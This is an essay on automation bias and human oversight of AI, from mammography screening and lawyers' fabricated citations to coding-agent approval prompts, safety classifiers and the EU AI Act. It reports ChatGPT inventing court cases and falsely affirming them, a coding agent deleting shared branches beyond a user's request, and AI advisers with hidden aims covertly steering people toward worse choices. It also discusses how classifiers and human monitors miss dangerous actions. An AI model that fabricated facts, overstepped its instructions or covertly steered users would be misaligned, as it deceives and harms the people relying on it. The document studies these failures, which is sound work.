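The simplest precaution is for doctors to reach their own conclusion before they see the AI's. Laboratory experiments with other tasks support this, but telling doctors to do it is not enough. The readers in the 2004 CAD experiment were told to study the films first, and they still did badly on cancers the software had not marked. Software can enforce the order, and AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a version of CAD that revealed its marks only after the user clicked on part of the image, though the researchers tested it on artificial images.

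The German programme provides better evidence from real patients. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Such an alert can only add a suspicion, so it cannot lead a radiologist to dismiss a correct one. It could still make radiologists less careful if they come to rely on it. The same software also labelled many mammograms as normal in advance, which might have the same effect.

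A second reader is the established safeguard in European breast screening. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a British trial of 31,057 women, one reader with computer-aided detection (CAD) caught 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it caught 87.7%. This is CAD's best result, although the single reader recalled slightly more women than the pair did. Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues reviewed this trial and others in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (2012) and judged the evidence insufficient to answer that question.

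Two readers who see the same AI marks may make the same mistake, so a clinic that wants two independent opinions has to keep the readings separate. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) studied this approach in 55,581 women in Stockholm, using the AI as an independent reader. Either the AI or a radiologist could send a mammogram to a joint discussion. The radiologists did not see the AI's result until that discussion, so it could not influence their first reading. One radiologist and the AI found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for two radiologists.

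The most radical option is to let the AI decide low-risk cases alone, as already happens in eye care. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and decides, without a specialist, whether to refer the patient. In its main trial, it detected 87% of patients with the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those without it. The evidence in breast screening is more indirect. Lauritzen and colleagues (2022) used 114,421 past Danish screenings to simulate a system in which AI alone cleared the low-risk mammograms and recalled the women with the most suspicious ones. The system would have caught 69.7% of cancers, compared with 70.8% for the radiologists, and cut their reading workload by 63%.

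If an AI clears the easy mammograms on its own, automation bias cannot affect those cases, but no doctor can catch the AI's mistakes in them. Clearing them also makes cancer less rare among the mammograms left for radiologists, but Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard psychologist who studies visual search, doubts that this would help much. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), he pointed out that if 0.4% of women screened have cancer, removing half the mammograms raises the share only to 0.8%. Cancer would still be absent from more than 99% of the images, and people miss more targets when targets are rare.

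## AI assistants and agents at work, 2023 to 2026

Researchers tested AI for breast screening in trials with tens of thousands of women. Most offices had no such evidence when their staff began using chatbots in 2023 and, later, AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps with little direction between steps. Evidence of over-reliance in office work comes mainly from court records and the AI companies' own data.

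### Invented citations in court

Roberto Mata sued Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight to New York in August 2019. When the airline asked a federal judge to dismiss the case, Mata's lawyers replied in March 2023 with a brief citing court decisions that did not exist. Steven Schwartz, who had practised law for more than 30 years, had done the research with ChatGPT. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases.

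A language model writes by choosing words that are likely to come next. Legal citations follow a fixed pattern of party names, volume numbers and page numbers, so a model can produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. Schwartz told the court he had thought of ChatGPT as a "super search engine", which would have returned either a real case or nothing.

Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that the case was real and was in the standard legal databases. Like the *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm, this was not an independent check. The lawyers then gave the court text from ChatGPT as if it came from the judges' opinions. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that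 using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper, but objected that the lawyers had stood by the fake opinions after the court questioned them.

*Mata v. Avianca* was the first such case to become widely known. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, had recorded 509 worldwide in his database by early November 2025. He said that autumn that two or three new ones were appearing each day, a pace that would bring the total to roughly 1,300 to 1,700 by December 2026. The true number is higher, because the database includes only cases that a court noticed and wrote about. The growth doesn't show that lawyers have become more careless, since some of it must come from wider use of AI and from judges and opponents who now know to look.

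Users of AI tools have received many warnings. Chatbots display notices that they can make mistakes, some judges require lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-generated text, and in July 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers that they must verify an AI tool's output as thoroughly as the task requires. Courts have also become harsher. In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case and referred them to the state bar, because fines and embarrassment had evidently not deterred others.

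Penalties probably do little because lawyers don't expect to make the error being punished. Suppose an AI tool invents one citation in 100 and a brief contains 20. About 18% of briefs will then include at least one invented case. But a lawyer who never checks has a 55% chance (0.99^60) of filing three clean briefs in a row, and may then conclude that checking is a waste of time. Many of the people in Charlotin's database also had no lawyer and may never have heard of the earlier cases.

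Adding people doesn't necessarily help either. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, one lawyer used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to colleagues at another firm, who put its contents into the brief. Nobody checked the citations, and about nine of the 27 were wrong. The retired judge overseeing the dispute wrote that the cited cases had persuaded him at first, and that he discovered the problem only when he looked them up. In May 2025 he ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000.

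Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested specialist research tools from the two largest legal publishers. The tools look up real documents before they answer, but they still gave false or unsupported answers between 17% and 33% of the time. Those were 2024 versions and the tools have probably improved, but lawyers will also check a tool less if it usually cites real cases.

Courts have kept the old lesson that a named person must answer for the result, but they have mostly ignored the lesson of Buncefield, where regulators concluded that protection should not depend on somebody responding in time. A filing system could compare every citation with a database of decisions and return any brief that cites a case missing from the database. The check would take seconds and would have stopped the *Mata* brief. It would not catch a brief that misdescribes a real case, so lawyers would still have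 to read the cases they cite.

### Approval prompts

A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and some commands can destroy work or expose passwords. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, so that the user could stop a mistake before it happened. But users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97% in August 2026.

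The approval rate alone does not show that anyone was careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9% of commands. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work. They may simply have preferred another approach, but they evidently read the plans.

Anthropic also had an outside company run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to allow an action, and it blocked 89% of them.

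| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table, derived from totals Anthropic published, also shows that the testers would have added little as a backup to the classifier. Of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, the testers caught six, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's. The numbers are small, but people and the classifier seem to have tended to miss the same commands.

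Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Operators of the Therac-25 had learned to dismiss its error messages in much the same way. The decline may partly be a selection effect, since testers who clicked fastest would have reached 50 prompts soonest. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts. People protecting their own projects would probably refuse more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they are very unlikely to approach 89%.

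An incident in Anthropic's internal log shows why even an attentive user can approve the wrong action. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are separate lines of work on a program. The agent deleted branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic does not say how much work was lost or whether anybody approved the command. An approval prompt showing the command would have looked like what the user had requested. To catch the mistake, the user would have needed to notice that the branches were on a shared server and that deleting them might be permanent.

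#### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, before the company changed the default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% | About 9% |

(A turn is the stretch of work that the agent does after each message from the user.)

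Anthropic argues that experienced users have changed how they supervise, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong, although the top row on its own looks like growing complacency. This change can be reasonable. An experienced manager doesn't approve each sentence an employee writes, and a user who no longer answers dozens of routine prompts has more attention for the work.

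The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt it. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. The people who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it.

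How safe it is to supervise an agent by interrupting it depends mostly on whether someone can undo its mistakes. A programmer can usually restore an earlier version of a file but cannot recall an email sent to a customer. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took for business customers were irreversible. A user who relies on interrupting has to be watching when one of these actions happens. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67% on complex ones.

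#### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on most Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The classifier lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task or asks the user.

The classifier's designers applied the lesson about independent backups. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but wrong explanation cannot affect its decision. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it allowed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

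The new default also follows the alarm guides written after Milford Haven, under which a message should interrupt someone only if it requires a real decision. It does less about the problem Bainbridge described. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who may have paid no attention for an hour, then has to make decisions about a task that is going badly.

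### Experts who follow an agent's lead

Users still make most of the decisions about what an agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimated from about 400,000 sessions that people made 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. An AI model produced these estimates by reading the transcripts, and it could record only who appeared to decide. A user who types "yes, use that method" might be exercising judgement or just agreeing.

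Knowing the subject seems to help people avoid over-trusting an agent. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even though this meant finishing less. The test had invalid answers to find, however, so the result may not apply to the many decisions at work that have several reasonable answers.

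Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial of such decisions with 50 analysts who all worked with causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. The question was whether experts really make the important choices when an agent does the work, or defer to it. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had offered its members a subsidised advice service, and its board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board's threshold was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%.

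The analysts faced five decisions, each with two defensible options:

| Decision | Option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels of productivity, with adjustments | Compare how much their productivity changed |
| Which farms the result should describe | All members | Only those that enrolled |
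| How to average the farms | Give bigger producers more weight | Count each farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about these instructions, and none guessed.

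Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the first four decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If no analyst opposed the agent just to be contrary, the coin flip determined the analyst's choice in about 72% of these decisions. In another 14%, the analyst would have chosen the agent's option anyway, and in the remaining 14%, the analyst chose the other option.

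Many analysts probably had no opinion at first. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also changed the minds of some analysts who had already taken a side. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

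Their own accounts gave little sign of this. When the analysts justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory does not explain these accounts. An analyst who found an argument convincing might by then sincerely regard it as their own. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether people were persuaded or just went along.

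#### The final recommendation

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the recommendation itself. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). The agent's effect on whether analysts recommended a policy that didn't fit their own estimate was 23 points, also not significant. With 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, so neither result shows that the agent had none.

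The agent might also matter less at this stage because the analyst's choice of measure and method already determines the estimate. An estimate of 6%, well above the board's threshold, leaves little to argue about. In an exploratory analysis, the four earlier coin flips alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent therefore seems to have influenced the recommendation mainly through the earlier steps.

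#### How much weight the trial can bear

The hidden instructions made the agent argue harder than it normally would, so 86% is probably too high for ordinary use. But the agent had preferences even without instructions, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. Such preferences matter when many people use the same model. If ten analysts chose independently between two equally attractive options, they would all agree about once in 500 times. If each followed the same agent 86% of the time, all ten would choose its preferred option 22% of the time, and a reader might mistake their agreement for strong evidence.

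The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance keeps researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result, so a late plan offers less protection. I doubt the delay matters for the main finding, which is far too large to come from a favourable choice of method. It would have mattered more if the researchers had reported the recommendation effect as significant. The more serious limits are that the trial used one task with artificial data, the analysts were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience.

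The analysts who used the agent also did better work than those who worked without AI, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with the agent, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without. The coin flips decided what the agent favoured, not who got to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, a cooperative that needed an answer would be much better off with the analysts who had the agent.

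This is why the trial doesn't fit the usual definition of automation bias very well. The radiologists who accepted a wrong rating from an AI could have seen that it was wrong, and a patient might have suffered. In this trial, both options were defensible and nothing in the data contradicted the agent's choice, so an analyst with no strong view lost little by accepting it.

Another experiment from 2026 did test harmful advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people consulted an AI about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. These advisers raised the odds that people preferred that option roughly five- to eightfold, and most users still called them helpful. Unlike Anthropic's analysts,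 the people they swayed ended up preferring something that served them badly.

The cooperative's board lost the analyst's independent judgement, which it would have assumed it was paying for. Turner (2026), a working data scientist, argues in *AI advice and expert judgment* that the code and calculations in an analysis can all be correct while the conclusion depends on choices the analyst barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for errors in the code and calculations will therefore miss the problem.

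The researchers suggest that agents should give the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before offering their own. Turner thinks users can already get some of this by telling their agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. Both ideas resemble the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021, in which people decided before they saw the AI's advice. Anthropic's trial applied another old lesson, that people's own reports are a poor guide to how much they rely on automation. Employers who ask staff to disclose their use of AI have not yet applied it. Most of these analysts could have written an honest account that didn't mention the agent.

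### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the more people use agents, the worse they get at supervising them. Their reasoning extends Bainbridge's. Agents can take unforeseen actions that can't be undone, so a person has to supervise them as they work. That person needs to know the task well, follow what the agent is doing, and stay alert enough to question it. But people who hand their work to an agent get less practice at the task, lose track of the details, and get used to approving what the agent does.

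Mitchell and colleagues also describe a danger that did not exist in the plants Bainbridge wrote about. Companies train AI models partly on people's reactions to them. If tired users approve bad actions, those approvals could teach the next model that such actions are acceptable, and its users would then have more bad actions to catch. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility. Whether it happens depends on which data a company uses and how carefully it filters them.

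The paper also answers several views on which the problem would be less serious:

| View | Reply |
|---|---|
| People can check the finished work | Some errors don't show in the output, and the agent may already have done something irreversible |
| Testing before release will find the faults | Nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, and testing long tasks is expensive |
| Agents can display their reasoning | There is too much of it to follow, and it may not reflect what actually drove the action |
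| Experts will notice mistakes | Experts over-rely too, especially just outside their own field |

Expertise may not protect people from automation bias. Iqbal's experts did check more, but in Anthropic's trial neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. The paper also cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. This complicates the finding that users read plans more carefully than prompts, because an agent can depart from its plan and still needs supervision after the user has read it carefully.

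The central claim combines two effects, and the evidence for them is uneven. The testers' falling refusal rate suggests that attention fades over a session. A loss of skill over months or years is plausible, but the position paper has no experiment of its own and relies partly on self-reports and studies of other technologies. The Polish colonoscopy study shows how hard it is to separate lost skill from other changes. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often is also weak evidence against a loss of skill.

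Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies building agents add friction at important moments, so that users stop and think, and design displays that help people keep track of the agent or catch up after looking away. They recommend that employers teach staff to recognise fatigue, rotate the people who supervise, and make sure they keep doing some of the work themselves. The advice to keep working by hand comes from Bainbridge, and airlines have been trying to follow it for years, with little data on whether pilots do fly by hand.

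Friction will be the hardest to get right. Every approval prompt once slowed users down, and Skitka found that adding the word "Verify" to instructions made no detectable difference. Friction would have to be rare and require something a person can't do by reflex, such as stating which files a command will delete. Companies also market agents as fast, so a developer that slows its product down may lose customers to one that doesn't.

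Organisations could at least measure whether their overseers are still paying attention. Airport security does this by occasionally inserting a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray display, and Anthropic's testers were checked in a similar way. An employer that planted a harmless fake command every few weeks would learn more about its overseers' attention than it could from a training certificate. Too many fakes could make staff distrust the agent, which was Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures, so the fakes would have to be rare and staff would need to know about them.

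Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are already expected to be aware of automation bias, but Mitchell and colleagues point out that such rules barely address whether a person can realistically follow them. For now, most of the burden falls on users. Developers tell them to double-check the output but don't give them a practical way to do it.

### AI models that trust their tools too much

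Using another AI model to do the checking avoids human fatigue, but a model can also over-rely on its sources. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in code, with notes from a program that analyses code without running it. Some notes were false, either listing a safety check that the code lacked (a false assurance) or listing a check as missing when it was there (a false alarm). Across 11 model set-ups and 16,572 audits, false assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

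Radiologists who were reassured by an unmarked mammogram made a similar mistake. Unlike an alarm, which gives the reader something specific to check, an assurance suggests that there is no need to look. The remedies also worked much as they do with people. Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the improvement disappeared when Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code. Checking each note against the code in a separate step, before the model gave its verdict, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. A second model gained about half as much, which could have been chance. The study covered only single functions in C and C++, so results might differ for larger programs. Still, developers who use one AI model to check another's work have good reason to verify assurances as well as alarms before the checker sees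 them.

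## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: a law that names automation bias

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, made automation bias a legal term. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one the Act mentions. The term appears in Article 14, on human oversight, which covers how a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. In July 2026 the EU postponed Article 14 to December 2027 at the earliest, so no company has to comply with it yet.

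### What the Act requires

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are part of products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. Others are used for a sensitive purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring, education or migration control. The European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

The duties in Article 14 fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. An organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital that buys mammography software, is a deployer.

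The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which has five paragraphs. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, the aim of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter accepting every ranking without reading the applications. Paragraph 3 lets the provider build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

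Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people who oversee it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that they may rely on it automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

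The provider has to do this only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a less risky system may need less.

Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate.

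Article 14 would not directly cover an AI autopilot, a ship's navigation system or a self-driving car. The Act puts aircraft, marine equipment and cars on a separate list, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added machinery to that list. The EU is supposed to write matching requirements into each industry's own rules. Coding agents and the chatbots that lawyers use for research are also generally outside Article 14, because neither use is on the Act's list of sensitive purposes. Article 14 would normally cover AI that reads mammograms, because it counts as a medical device.

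The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out separate duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. A deployer that has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed must stop using it and inform the provider and the regulator. The requirement for authority and support could matter more than it seems to, because the Buncefield supervisors already knew that their gauge was unreliable and needed support more than a warning.

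Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old hiring tool for years without Article 14 applying to it.

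### Does awareness reduce the error?

The evidence that awareness helps is weak. The training that Skitka tested reduced only commission errors, and flawed advice still misled doctors in the Pakistani ChatGPT trial after a 20-hour course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as merely a requirement to notify. If providers only add a paragraph to a manual, it will probably help even less than a course.

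Awareness also doesn't tell operators which output to doubt. Suppose a doctor has time to recheck one scan in ten thoroughly. If she picks scans at random, she will catch about 10% of the system's errors, however well she understands automation bias. If the system flags the tenth of scans on which it is least certain, and these contain half of its errors, she can catch that half by rechecking them instead. The duties to make a system's limits clear and its output interpretable could therefore reduce automation bias more than the duty to keep operators aware of it.

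Warnings about automation bias can also make users too distrustful. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that providers might comply by encouraging users to reject the system's output. The deployer and the people affected by its decisions would then suffer the consequences when users reject correct advice. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a preference for human errors over decisions that a machine has in effect made. That preference is defensible in a court, but less so in a hospital where the AI finds cancers that doctors miss.

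### Do two people check independently?

The value of the two-person rule depends on its requirement that the reviewers check each match "separately". If each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in five, two independent reviewers will both confirm one in 25. If the second reviewer copies the first one's verdict half the time, both will confirm about one in eight. In Skitka's experiment, pairs who worked side by side made as many errors as people working alone.

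Two reviewers who never meet can still make the same mistake, because they look at the same photographs. Software that searches millions of faces tends to return people who closely resemble the person in the image, and the resemblance that caused the software's error can also mislead both reviewers.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, after software matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred security image. A security contractor had also picked him out of a set of photographs, but she had seen the theft only on the recording. Asking Williams where he had been at the time would have been a better check, because his answer would not have depended on the image.

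The possible exemption for police and border authorities is a larger weakness, since they are among the most likely users. Article 26 partly makes up for it. Police who search recordings for a particular suspect generally need authorisation from a court or another authority whose decisions are binding, and they can't make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on the match alone.

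### The legal criticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms a legitimacy they don't deserve. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his alternative, institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm, including with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then submit that justification for democratic review and approval.

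Green's first claim is too broad, because some forms of oversight work, such as German radiologists' second look at mammograms after an AI alert. But he is right to demand evidence that oversight works, as engineers should for any other safeguard. A regulator who relies on an untested overseer could be as wrong as anyone who relied on the disabled high-level switch at Buncefield.

Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the law should address automation bias but doubt that Article 14 does it well. One problem is that the duty falls only on the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. Over-reliance also depends on workload, staffing and whether anyone is held accountable for mistakes, all of which the deployer controls. They argue that courts should read Article 26's requirement for "necessary" training and support as including awareness of automation bias, although Article 26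 does not mention the bias.

The duty is also hard to enforce, because awareness is a state of mind and one wrong decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who might look for signs such as the time spent on each decision. For example, an expert might find from the logs that a reviewer approved 400 applications in an hour, an average of nine seconds each.

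Even an expert may not know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether they relied too much on the system or used their own judgement.

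The definition of high-risk also has a gap. A provider can decide for itself that a system with a listed purpose poses no significant risk, for example because it does not replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. But people who over-rely on a system can let it determine their decision even if its maker meant it only as support. The exemption is therefore partly based on the assumption that the automation bias described in Article 14 will not occur.

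EU data protection law has a more realistic test, based on what determined the outcome and not only on whether a trained person was present. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's final decision depends heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

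### The standards that are supposed to fill it in

The best argument for Article 14 is that it gives technical standards a legal basis. A company that follows a standard the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the matching part of the Act. Standards can be more specific than a law and are easier to revise. Laux and Ruschemeier want standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that providers have to keep up with it. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias would be ideal, but expect little willingness to pay for it.

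The standards are late, and the EU cited this as one reason for the postponement. The first standard published in support of the Act, announced in CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), covers how providers manage quality. It gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

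The standard on human oversight is still a draft. The contents list of *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, includes clauses on awareness of automation bias, overload, reaction time and the independence of people who review biometric matches. It also lists a clause on testing for automation bias, which Article 14 does not explicitly require. The testing clause is close to what Laux and Ruschemeier wanted, and it would give some force to Green's demand for evidence if the final version keeps it and makes the tests realistic.

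Public consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2026. As a temporary measure, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the final vote after a successful consultation, leaving any comments for the next version. If they take this route with the oversight standard, a flaw that a psychologist spotted in the testing clause might not be fixed until the second edition. Until a final version appears, providers can use non-binding advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

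### How this compares with aviation

Aviation also relies on people to supervise automation, but it surrounds them with institutions that most users of AI don't have.

| What aviation has | Closest EU equivalent for AI | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accident investigation | Providers of high-risk systems investigate their own serious incidents, from December 2027 at the earliest | The NTSB already investigates some crashes of automated cars |
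| Confidential reporting of mistakes and near misses | No general system | Voluntary databases, compiled largely from news reports |
| Training for each aircraft type | "Necessary" training for overseers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Mostly left to employers |
| Recurrent simulator checks | None in the Act, though the draft standard covers testing for automation bias | Mostly left to employers |
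| Certification of cockpit displays | Providers assess most systems with listed purposes themselves, while outside bodies check many medical devices | The FDA already reviews many medical AI products before sale |

Aviation investigators are independent of the airline, the manufacturer and the regulator, so they can criticise any of them, as the NTSB did when it faulted the FAA over the Guam crash. Article 73 of the AI Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the authorities, usually within 15 days, and to investigate it. AECL investigated its own machine after the early Therac-25 overdoses and failed to find the software errors.

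Some reporting duties are already in force. Since August 2025, the EU has required companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In the United States, NHTSA has required reports of certain crashes involving automated driving since 2021, and a California law has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. These rules cover crashes or severe harm, so reports made under them would not show that lawyers were filing invented citations. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary.

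The larger gap is that providers do not have to report near misses, which do not count as "serious incidents" under the Act. A provider would not have to report the equivalent of the Davis-Besse incident that preceded Three Mile Island. Pilots have a reason to admit mistakes because NASA's confidential reporting system removes their names and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A provider that reports an incident under the AI Act is writing to an authority that may fine it up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it has a reason to interpret "serious" narrowly.

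A reporting system still depends on people using it, and nobody told Boeing about the autothrottle problem that an Asiana instructor had discovered.

An airline pilot needs a qualification for each type of airliner and must pass regular simulator checks, typically every six months for a captain. The AI Act's general training rule, Article 4, has applied since February 2025 and covers more than high-risk systems. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The 2026 amendment, which the EU justified by the burden on smaller companies, requires only measures to support the development of AI literacy and says organisations need not guarantee any particular level. An office could now plausibly comply with a general course that never mentions the product its staff use.

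AI products also change faster than aircraft. When an airline adds a new version of an aircraft, its pilots train on the differences, although the first 737 MAX crash showed that this training can miss some. A company can replace the model behind an AI assistant overnight, and users may keep relying on habits they formed with the old one.

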